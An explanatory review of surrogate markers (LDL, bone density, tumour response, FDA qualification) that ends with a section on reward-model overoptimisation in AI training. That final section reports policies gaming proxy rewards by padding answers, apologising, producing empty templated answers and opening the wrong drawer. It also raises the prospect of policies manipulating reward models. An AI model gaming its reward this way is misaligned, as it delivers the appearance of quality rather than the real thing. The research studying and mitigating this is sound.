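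Comparisons within one trial will be more informative than comparisons between trials, which differ in the drug, the patients and the length of treatment. People who have never had a heart attack tend to get less intensive treatment, so if lepodisiran works only in them, researchers will have to compare people with similar LDL levels to tell whether the benefit came from early treatment or high background risk.

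Muvalaplin can help test whether benefit depends on how a drug lowers Lp(a), not only on how much. If it prevented events and the two RNA drugs did not, despite their larger reductions, the level of Lp(a) would be a poor guide to benefit. Even if all three drugs fail, Lp(a) could still do its damage in the first decades of life, before any of these trials starts treatment.

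## Meta-analyses that compare drug classes

Some markers have predicted benefit for several drug classes, and LDL cholesterol has the longest record of doing so. Researchers can look for such markers by pooling outcome trials of different classes and checking whether the same change in the marker brings the same benefit in each.

### LDL cholesterol

*Association Between Lowering LDL-C and Cardiovascular Risk Reduction Among Different Therapeutic Interventions* (Silverman, Ference and colleagues, 2016) pooled 49 trials with about 312,000 participants and nine kinds of treatment. Statins gave a relative risk of major vascular events of 0.77 for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL (95 per cent interval 0.71 to 0.84). The combined figure for diet, ezetimibe, bile acid sequestrants and surgery that bypasses part of the small intestine was 0.75 (0.66 to 0.86).

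All five treatments end in the same step, in which the liver makes more LDL receptors and removes more LDL particles from the blood. They reach it in different ways. For example, ezetimibe blocks the absorption of cholesterol from the gut, and bile acid sequestrants make the liver use up cholesterol to replace lost bile acids. Their consistent results are therefore good evidence about lowering LDL through that step, but weaker evidence about drugs that lower LDL without it.

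For the other four classes, the researchers compared the observed relative risk with the one they expected from the fall in LDL.

| Class | Expected relative risk | Observed relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Niacin | 0.91 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| Fibrates | 0.94 | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) |
| CETP inhibitors | 0.90 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09) |
| PCSK9 inhibitors | 0.61 | 0.49 (0.34 to 0.71) |

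Niacin did about as well as expected. Fibrates did better, probably because they also reduce other particles that carry apoB, which an LDL test doesn't measure. CETP inhibitors did worse, though the analysis predates the anacetrapib trial. The figure for PCSK9 inhibitors came from early trials with few events.

Much larger trials of PCSK9 inhibitors followed, along with one of bempedoic acid, which blocks an earlier step in cholesterol production than statins do. The predictions below apply the figure of 0.77 per mmol/L to the difference in LDL between each trial's arms, usually measured within the first year.

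| Trial | Drug | Median follow-up | Difference in LDL (mmol/L) | Predicted hazard ratio | Observed hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOURIER (2017) | Evolocumab (PCSK9) | 2.2 years | 1.45 | 0.68 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.92) |
| ODYSSEY OUTCOMES (2018) | Alirocumab (PCSK9) | 2.8 years | about 1.3 | 0.71 | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) |
| VESALIUS-CV (2025) | Evolocumab (PCSK9) | 4.6 years | about 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.89) |
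| CLEAR Outcomes (2023) | Bempedoic acid | 3.4 years | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) |

All four trials found a clear benefit, so LDL correctly predicted that both new classes would help. The size of the benefit also fit the prediction for bempedoic acid, but the PCSK9 inhibitors achieved only about half the predicted benefit on a logarithmic scale.

Shorter treatment explains part of the shortfall. In the statin trials, the benefit per mmol/L was only about half as large in the first year as in later years, and the FOURIER investigators considered their result consistent with statins when they compared the same years of treatment. Treatment length is a weaker explanation for VESALIUS-CV, which lasted about as long as a typical statin trial. Its result (0.75) was closer to the prediction on a narrower endpoint that excluded procedures to restore blood flow. Some of the remaining gap may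 come from differences in endpoints and from patients who stopped or changed treatment.

A drug can also lower LDL through the liver's receptors and still do harm. Oestrogen increases the number of these receptors, and in the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, oestrogen with progestin lowered LDL by about 13 per cent. That should have prevented roughly a tenth of coronary events. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) instead reported a hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54). Hormone therapy also promotes blood clots, which an LDL test doesn't detect.

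### Tumour measurements in colorectal cancer

Progression-free survival became a weaker surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer, and the growing number of later treatments may not be the only reason. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships that vary across treatment*, point to differences between drug classes. The early analysis that found a strong association included only modern chemotherapy, whereas a later one that found a weaker association also included a range of targeted drugs. If the relation between the effects on progression-free and overall survival differs by class, an analysis that fits one line to all the classes will find more scatter than there is within any one of them.

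*The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 66 trials, grouped by drug mechanism. Some drugs block EGFR, a receptor that stimulates cancer cells to grow, and others block VEGF, a signal that makes blood vessels grow towards the tumour. Many trials combined one of these with chemotherapy.

They judged each surrogate by the line relating treatment effects on the surrogate to those on the clinical endpoint. The intercept should be zero, so that a drug with no effect on the surrogate is predicted to have no effect on the clinical endpoint. The slope should not be zero. The conditional variance, or how much the true effects scatter around the line, should be as small as possible.

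Progression-free survival met these criteria well across all classes combined. The scatter was smaller within most individual classes, but the classes' lines did not differ distinctly. So for this marker, knowing a drug's mechanism made the prediction somewhat more precise but did not change it much.

Tumour response, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, depended more on the class. As a predictor of the effect on progression-free survival it had a conditional variance of 0.19 (95 per cent credible interval 0.12 to 0.27) across all trials, but only 0.03 (0.00 to 0.08) in trials of EGFR drugs with chemotherapy. (A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.)

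The variances are on the log hazard ratio scale, so their square roots, 0.44 and 0.17, are the standard deviations around the line's prediction. If the line predicts a hazard ratio of 0.70, then with a standard deviation of 0.44 the true hazard ratio could be from about 0.30 to 1.64, a range that includes both a large benefit and serious harm. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the range is 0.50 to 0.98. Tumour response is therefore nearly useless for predicting the effect of an arbitrary drug, but moderately useful for another drug that blocks EGFR.

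Even for EGFR drugs, tumour response was not a perfect surrogate, because the intercept was not zero. The relation was also weak in patients whose tumours had a KRAS mutation, which makes tumours resistant to these drugs. Because EGFR trials supplied most of the data on tumour response, Poad and colleagues could conclude little about the other classes.

### How a model borrows between classes

Analysing each class separately avoids mixing different relations, but a new class may have only two or three trials, too few to estimate a line. Pooling everything gives a precise line that may be wrong for the class in question. Hierarchical models are a compromise. Papanikos and colleagues start from the usual straight line, but let every class have its own:

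true effect on outcome = a + b × true effect on marker + scatter

The version with *full exchangeability* treats the classes' intercepts (a) and slopes (b) as draws from common bell curves. The model estimates the centre and width of these curves along with each class's line. This pulls each class's estimates towards the average of all classes, more strongly if the class has few trials or the classes seem much alike.

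Suppose a class's own trials suggest a slope of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.3, and the average slope over all classes is 0.5, with a standard deviation between classes of 0.2. The model weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so 0.9 gets a weight of 1/0.09, or about 11, and 0.5 gets a weight of 1/0.04, or 25. The combined estimate is 0.62. If the class had many more trials, reducing its standard error to 0.1, the estimate would be 0.82, because the class's own data would count for more.

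This tradeoff is worthwhile if the classes are similar. If the class in the example works quite differently from the rest and its true slope is 0.9, full exchangeability moves the estimate away from the true value. *Partial exchangeability* allows for this. For each class, the model includes the possibility that the slope comes from the common bell curve and the possibility that it is unrelated to the others, in which case only the class's own trials are used to estimate it. The data determine how much weight each possibility gets. With equal weights, the estimate would be about 0.76, halfway between 0.62 and 0.9.

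### Predicting the effect of an unseen class

A hierarchical model also shows how much less we know about an untested class. Suppose a drug improves a marker by 4 points and belongs to a well-studied class with a slope of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05. The true effects in individual trials scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3. The predicted improvement in the outcome is 2 points, with a standard deviation of the square root of (4 × 0.05)² + 0.3², or 0.36, so the 95 per cent range is 1.3 to 2.7.

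Now suppose the drug belongs to a new class. If the average slope over all classes is 0.5, the best guess is still 2 points. But the new class's slope is unknown, and slopes vary between classes along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. This raises the standard deviation of the prediction to the square root of (4 × 0.2)² + 0.3², or 0.85, and widens the range to between 0.3 and 3.7 points.

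| | Prediction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Another drug of the known class | 2 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, with unlimited trials of the known class | 2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| A drug of a new class | 2 | 0.3 to 3.7 |

More trials of the known class would hardly change the last row. Changing it much would take trials of additional classes, which would show more precisely how much slopes differ between classes. Few markers have been tested in enough classes for this. Even if we knew the slopes of five classes exactly and their standard deviation was 0.2, the true standard deviation between classes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57.

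Even the wider range can miss the true result. The new drug in the earlier worked example improved its marker by 20 points but left patients 1 point worse off. With the figures used here, the model would predict a gain of about 2 to 18 points, because the known classes don't differ in direct harm. Partial exchangeability is more cautious but uninformative. With no data on the new class, the model can't estimate whether that class resembles the others, so the analyst's starting assumption determines how wide the range is.

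Researchers usually don't check whether these models work for new drug classes. Poad and colleagues left out one trial at a time and predicted its result from the rest, and the predictions based on progression-free survival were good. But the remaining trials normally included others of the same class. Leaving out a whole class at a time would better test how well the models predict results for a new mechanism.

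### Bone density

Bone mineral density (BMD) has undergone something closer to that test. The Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) collected data from old osteoporosis trials for more than a decade to persuade the FDA to accept BMD in place of fractures as a trial endpoint. According to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), SABRE obtained data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials from about 15 companies.

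*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) uses SABRE data from 22 placebo-controlled trials, with 122,235 participants, to examine whether mechanism matters. Seventeen of the trials tested antiresorptives, which slow the breakdown of bone. The other five tested three versions of parathyroid hormone (PTH), which stimulates bone building; romosozumab, which stimulates building and slows breakdown; and odanacatib, which slows breakdown but largely spares building.

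The researchers fitted a line relating each drug's effect on hip bone density to its effect on fractures, first for all drugs and then for antiresorptives alone.

| Fractures, and when density was measured | Trials (all / antiresorptive) | R-squared, all drugs (95% interval) | R-squared, antiresorptives (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal, 24 months | 14 / 12 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 0.78 (0.37 to 0.87) |
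| All clinical, 24 months | 15 / 13 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 0.65 (0.19 to 0.80) |
| Spinal, 12 months | 17 / 12 | 0.59 (0.19 to 0.75) | 0.70 (0.23 to 0.83) |
| All clinical, 12 months | 21 / 16 | 0.46 (0.11 to 0.65) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.71) |

(Spinal fractures are those visible on X-rays, many of which cause no symptoms. Clinical fractures are those that come to a doctor's attention.)

Vilaca and colleagues conclude that changes in hip density predict protection against fractures whatever the drug's mechanism. The similarity of 0.73 and 0.78 only weakly supports this, because 12 of the 14 trials are in both analyses. The other two tested teriparatide, a form of PTH, and odanacatib. There were too few trials of other drugs to fit a separate line for them.

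The other drugs' positions relative to the line are more informative. Teriparatide and odanacatib lay on it at 24 months. At 12 months, romosozumab had raised density by about 6 per cent, much more than the PTH drugs, but its result was still within the prediction limits, the range in which a further trial's result should fall. All three PTH drugs prevented more spinal fractures than the line predicted, although their trials were small. This test is somewhat circular, because the line was fitted to these trials too, and odanacatib's was one of the largest.

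In three more trials, patients received a bone-building drug followed by an antiresorptive. The researchers compared these trials with thresholds calculated from the other trials. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest gain in bone density for which the prediction limits exclude an increase in fractures. At 24 months it was 1.43 per cent for spinal fractures and 2.04 per cent for all clinical fractures.

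| Trial | Bone-building drug | Extra gain in hip density | Odds ratio for spinal fractures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVExtend | Abaloparatide (acts like PTH) | 4.3% | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| FRAME | Romosozumab | 5.5% | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.41) |
| ARCH | Romosozumab | 3.8% | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.64) |

All three gains exceeded both thresholds, and all three treatments reduced fractures, but the size of the reduction was harder to predict. ACTIVExtend and ARCH had similar gains in density, but their odds ratios differ by more than chance would easily explain. Together with the 12-month results, this suggests that drugs acting like PTH protect the spine in ways that a hip scan doesn't fully detect. A developer who relied on density might underrate such a drug, which is a much less dangerous mistake than approving one that causes fractures.

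The SABRE regression treats every trial as a draw from a single population and, unlike the hierarchical models, has no term for differences between drug classes. Its prediction limits therefore apply to another trial of drugs similar to those already included. For a new class, the limits should be wider and the threshold higher.

SABRE's pooled analysis also left out the best-known counterexample, the trial of sodium fluoride. The osteoporosis researcher Susan Ott raises this objection in an opinion article summarised in RheumNow's *A Better Approach to Preventing Osteoporotic Fractures* (2026). Fluoride increased density by 12 per cent in the neck of the thigh bone, part of the region that a total hip scan covers. In FRAME, a 5.5 per cent gain accompanied 74 per cent lower odds of spinal fracture. That result lay on or near the line, so fluoride should have reduced fractures even more.

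### What the FDA accepts

The FDA (2025) qualified total hip density as a validated surrogate endpoint on 19 December 2025. Companies can now measure efficacy in phase 3 trials by the percentage change in density over 24 months instead of by fractures. The agency's notice specifies the patients (postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture), the type of scan and the trial phase, but it does not restrict the drug's mechanism.

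The FDA's table of surrogates already lists bone density for osteoporosis in men and for osteoporosis caused by steroid drugs, but only once a drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Density was thus a way to extend a proven drug to new patients. The qualification goes further and allows a drug to reach the market without any such proof.

FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* describes an earlier, more limited proposal from SABRE. It would have required a minimum gain in hip density, for example 3 per cent, and later studies to confirm the benefit after an accelerated approval. The final notice contains neither condition. The drug developer Entera Bio (2025) reports that the FDA, in its review, treats the threshold effects as reference points for planning trials, not as a strict pass mark.

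Entera is likely to be among the first to benefit. Its drug EB613 is a tablet form of teriparatide, so the mechanism is not new. Entera Bio (2026) announced in June that it had received positive feedback from the FDA on a trial of about 750 women that would measure hip bone density at 12 months and continue to 24 months for further data. The FDA seems flexible about the time point, even though the association with fractures was weaker at 12 months in the SABRE data.

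For other diseases, some mechanisms in the FDA's table are narrow and others are much broader. The FDA lists three specific mechanisms for high uric acid in gout, but only "lipid-lowering" for LDL cholesterol in adults. That term describes what the drug does to the marker, so it would cover a CETP inhibitor as well as a statin.

Many entries are labeled "mechanism agnostic", including blood pressure for hypertension, kidney function for chronic kidney disease and most cancer endpoints. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints to Support FDA Marketing* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains that the FDA uses this label when drugs with many different mechanisms can act on the disease pathway that contains the marker.

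A marker can have the "mechanism agnostic" label even if no one has checked it in each drug class. Blood pressure comes close to having been checked that way, since trials of several classes show fewer cardiovascular events as pressure falls, though beta-blockers prevent fewer strokes than other drugs do. But pathological complete response in breast cancer has the same label despite a very weak trial-level association. For that endpoint, the label means only that the FDA will consider it for drugs of any kind.

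Because the agency decides case by case, a company with a new class of drug can't tell from the table whether a marker will be enough.

### Does each new class need its own outcome trial?

Those who would trust bone density for new drug classes can point to the SABRE data, which include seven kinds of drug that act on bone cells in several ways. They also argue that fluoride was an exception for a reason researchers now understand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that fluoride makes bone brittle by changing the chemistry of its mineral, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build and break down bone. IFP adds that the FDA now expects evidence from animals that bone strength rises with density, and that fluoride would fail this test before reaching patients.

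This argument works well for fluoride but is less reassuring about the next exception, because researchers worked out why fluoride bone was brittle only after the trial gave them a reason to look. The animal test is more useful because researchers can run it in advance, measuring how much force it takes to break the bone. It would probably also identify strontium ranelate as an exception. Strontium atoms from that drug replace some of the calcium in bone, which makes density scans read too high.

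Requiring fracture data also makes trials larger and more expensive. IFP estimates that a fracture trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, takes three to five years and usually costs more than $500 million, while a density trial might need 500 to 1,000 participants and cost less than $100 million. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, suggests that the difficulty of fracture trials may partly explain why no class with a distinct mechanism has reached the world market since romosozumab. If the alternative to density trials is no new drugs, some risk of error is worth accepting.

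Kawaguchi nonetheless thinks that a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence, since the evidence for density comes from the mechanisms and trial conditions in SABRE. He gives the example of a drug that prevents fractures in ways density doesn't reflect, which a density trial would undervalue. The fluoride trial shows that a density trial can also overvalue a drug.

A stronger reason for large trials is that they can detect harms unrelated to bone density. Odanacatib prevented fractures, as its effect on density predicted, but Merck abandoned it because it increased the risk of stroke. Suppose a drug raises the number of strokes during a trial from 2 to 3 per 100 women. With 8,000 women in each arm, that is 80 extra strokes. With 250 in each arm, it is two or three, too few to distinguish from chance. Ott also worries that suppressing bone turnover for years may let tiny cracks accumulate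 and cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone, which a two-year trial would miss.

Both sides are partly right. The SABRE data make it likely that a drug which raises bone density by acting on bone cells will prevent fractures. But they can't show that the drug is safe, and unknown harms are most likely with a new mechanism. A sensible compromise would be to approve such a drug based on its effect on bone density, after tests of bone strength in animals, and require a large safety study once it is on sale.

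How much a drug's mechanism differs from those of proven drugs also matters more than whether it is called new. Bempedoic acid blocks an enzyme that no earlier heart drug had blocked, but it lowers LDL through the same receptors as a statin. CETP inhibitors, by contrast, change what lipoprotein particles contain. A developer should therefore ask where the new drug's causal pathway joins that of the proven drugs, and what else the drug does before that point.

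### How often do surrogates fail in a new class?

No one seems to have published a count of how often a marker validated in one drug class fails in the next. The rate can't be estimated from famous failures such as fluoride, torcetrapib and interleukin-2, because textbooks repeat surprising results and seldom mention the many times a marker worked as expected. Dividing the known failures by the number of surrogates in use would not give the rate either, because most drugs approved on a surrogate in a new class never get an outcome trial large enough to reveal a failure.

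The FDA's table has the opposite bias. It leaves out surrogates that the FDA no longer accepts, including those that supported an accelerated approval before a later trial failed to show a benefit, so it makes surrogates look more successful than they have been.

For individual markers, the pooled analyses do show how a small number of drug classes performed. Of the four classes that Silverman and colleagues compared with expectations, one did clearly worse than its effect on LDL predicted and one did clearly better. For bone density, the results for all seven kinds of drug in SABRE broadly agree. Even if these seven were a random sample of possible mechanisms, seven successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 per cent (0.65 to the seventh power is about 0.05). The sample is not random, because companies rarely run a large fracture trial unless earlier research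 suggests that the drug strengthens bone.

To get a usable estimate of how often markers fail in new drug classes, researchers would have to list in advance every marker with a good trial-level association in at least one class, then find every later class with both marker results and an outcome trial. They would also have to define failure beforehand. PCSK9 inhibitors delivered about half of the predicted benefit, which is a failure by a strict standard, but they clearly met the standard that matters most to patients, which is whether the drug helps at all.

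## Controlled experiments on reward models under optimisation

Testing a reward model under optimisation mostly takes computing time, whereas testing a marker in a new drug class takes thousands of patients and several years. Researchers can therefore repeat the reward model experiment with different model sizes, amounts of data and strengths of optimisation. In most of these experiments, the policy's answers improve at first, then get worse as the policy is overoptimised against the reward model.

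### Why an accurate reward model can fail

Optimisation selects for high-scoring answers, including kinds that the reward model's accuracy check hardly covered. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimisation favours both kinds of answer.

Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error. On average, quality then accounts for two-thirds of any gain in the score (1 / 1.5), so a policy whose average score rises by 3 points has improved by only 2. Gao and colleagues point out that quality would then keep rising with the score, however far optimisation went. Random errors therefore explain why the reward model overestimates improvement, but something else must be making the answers worse.

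The new answers may lie outside the data. If longer answers were nearly always better among those the starting policy gave, the fitted model will reward length. The data contain few extremely long answers, so the score can keep rising with every extra paragraph, even after extra paragraphs have begun to make the answer worse. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

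Length may also never have improved answers, and well-informed answers may just have tended to be longer. If so, padding an answer raises its score without improving it, much as a drug can improve a marker that lies off the causal path.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows mathematically that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. A reward model that can't reproduce human judgement exactly has to make errors somewhere. Fitting it to the starting policy's answers pushes those errors onto answers that policy rarely gives, because errors there add least to the training loss. The new policy may give such answers very often.

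Even very rare errors in a reward model can lead optimisation to select bad answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of this. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is bad but scores higher than any good one. A check of 500 answers would include no bad ones 61 per cent of the time, and even if it included one, the reward model's accuracy would still look excellent. But best-of-1,000 sampling would pick a bad answer 63 per cent of the time, and best-of-5,000 sampling more than 99 per cent of the time.

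### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

Most later work follows the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, which uses a large reward model in place of the human judge. In their study, this model had 6 billion parameters. The proxy reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

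gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score is set to zero. The number α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
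| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at a distance of α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, α/β. In this example, best-of-n sampling would need 24 million answers per prompt to reach zero gain, so in practice it fails gradually.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can move it much further from its starting point. Its curve was d(α − β ln d), which falls more slowly after the peak, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance where it peaks. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

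Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores took longer to fall. Training on four times as many comparisons also improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

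The same failure occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that their gold score, here based on GPT-4's preferences, also rises and then falls. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and quality. It did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length is not the only feature that policies exploit.

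### What a synthetic gold score cannot show

The gold score in these experiments is another model's output, so it measures how far a policy has departed from what the large model rewards, which may not be what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model fitted to those human judgements would have scored the hand as steadily improving.

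Two reward models may also share errors, especially if they were trained on similar data. If both overrate long answers, padding raises both scores and looks like an improvement in the experiment. Real quality may then start to decline before the gold score does. The general shape of the curves is better evidence than the position of any particular peak.

Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to develop strategies for manipulating the reward model itself. They warned that the curves might no longer fit policies that could, and today's models are far more capable.

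More recent experiments deal with some of these weaknesses by using a gold measure that has less in common with the proxy.

### Rubrics and apologies

Many developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model acting as judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with such rewards, once on medical questions and once on scientific ones. GPT-4o mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

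On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. The stronger judge's score fell much further on the scientific questions, from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. By then the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the length limit.

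A constant bias in the judge would shift every score by the same amount, so it can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the empty templates suggest the decline was real.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time. With half the criteria left out, the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on scientific ones. They ran each condition only once, though smaller models also gained a few points.

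This slows the decline but does not prevent it. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Stopping at the peak, when the ordinary policy scored 67.5 per cent, would have worked much better. But a developer can find the peak only by checking with a better judge, which cost 20 times as much to run. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad, but this scored lower (27.0 per cent on medical questions) than making no change.

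Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a cruder failure. Their reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. They give no measurements for this case, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. The example is still useful because apologies in a few answers do no harm, and a reviewer who read only the training data could easily overlook them.

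### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a failure that develops while the policy gets better at its task, so there is no falling gold score to warn of it. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that compares camera images with the instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so their gold measure did not depend on another model's judgement.

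| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

(Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.)

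The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. It opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of attempts before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's record. Each figure comes from 120 attempts.

Robometer's overall accuracy hid a weakness on one kind of failure. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but in most failures the robot had made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. On wrong-drawer failures, which training made more common, it scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

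Luo and colleagues explain this by arguing that, under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower on average than successes.

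A developer can apply this rule before training, because it needs only the starting policy's attempts, each labelled with what happened. That took at most 512 attempts in these experiments, whereas one training run took 5,040. The rule was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, and in that arrangement training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, wrong stacks disappeared.

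The rule works only for failures that someone has already thought of, because a failure needs a defined category before it can have its own average score. Luo and colleagues could count wrong drawers because they had defined that category.

In their repair, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position after each attempt, then produces new images for the reward model, Robometer, to score instead. Moving the wrong drawer then earns no reward. In the table, this removes nearly all of the harm while keeping all of the benefit. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of attempts. The method needs a simulator during training, and it has no obvious equivalent for written answers, because nobody can simply reset the irrelevant parts of an answer.

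### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The usual safeguard in language models is the KL penalty. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked no better than early stopping. For a policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the proxy score makes the result look better than it is. They note that other training settings might give a different answer.

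A penalty of the right strength can thus keep a policy from going past its peak, but it doesn't raise the peak. It is less useful against the wrong-drawer failure, which grew with distance at every point Luo and colleagues checked. Stopping earlier would have reduced successes as well as wrong-drawer failures.

How far optimisation can usefully move a policy depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the number of samples that gave the highest gold score.

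That peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. The growth is slow because comparisons can identify the best answers only among those they cover, and the best of a large random sample is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add at most about 2.3 nats to it.

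The formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the peaks for the smallest proxy model, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The formula still fitted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, so the pattern doesn't require a perfectly consistent judge. The researchers have not yet tested it with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

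### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Developers can combine several reward models into an ensemble, either by averaging their scores or by lowering the score of answers on which they disagree. This works well for errors that differ between the models. In the earlier example with an error variance of 0.5, two-thirds of a gain in score was real. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.1 and raises the real share of the gain to 91 per cent. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, the real share is 77 per cent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

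Reward models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as a preference for length, and they won't disagree where they share an error. Yang and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others which found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. An ensemble also takes more compute than a single model, because developers have to train and run every model in it.

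Ackermann and colleagues instead refit a single reward model during training. They reuse the old comparisons but apply importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. If each of the two answers in a comparison has become twice as likely, the full weight is 4. They then continue training the policy, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy rather than the original one.

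On a task of summarising forum posts, the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent for a policy with 1 billion parameters, and from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent for one with 6.9 billion. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 to 4 points. In a separate set of single runs, the researchers tested which part of the method produced the gains.

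| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| KL penalty measured from the latest policy, same reward model | 67.5% |
| The same, with one refitted reward model | 68.6% |
| The same, with two refitted reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the penalty produced about two-thirds of the gain. The ordinary penalty may simply have held the policy too close to its starting point. Tuning the penalty's strength did help, though not as much as the full method.

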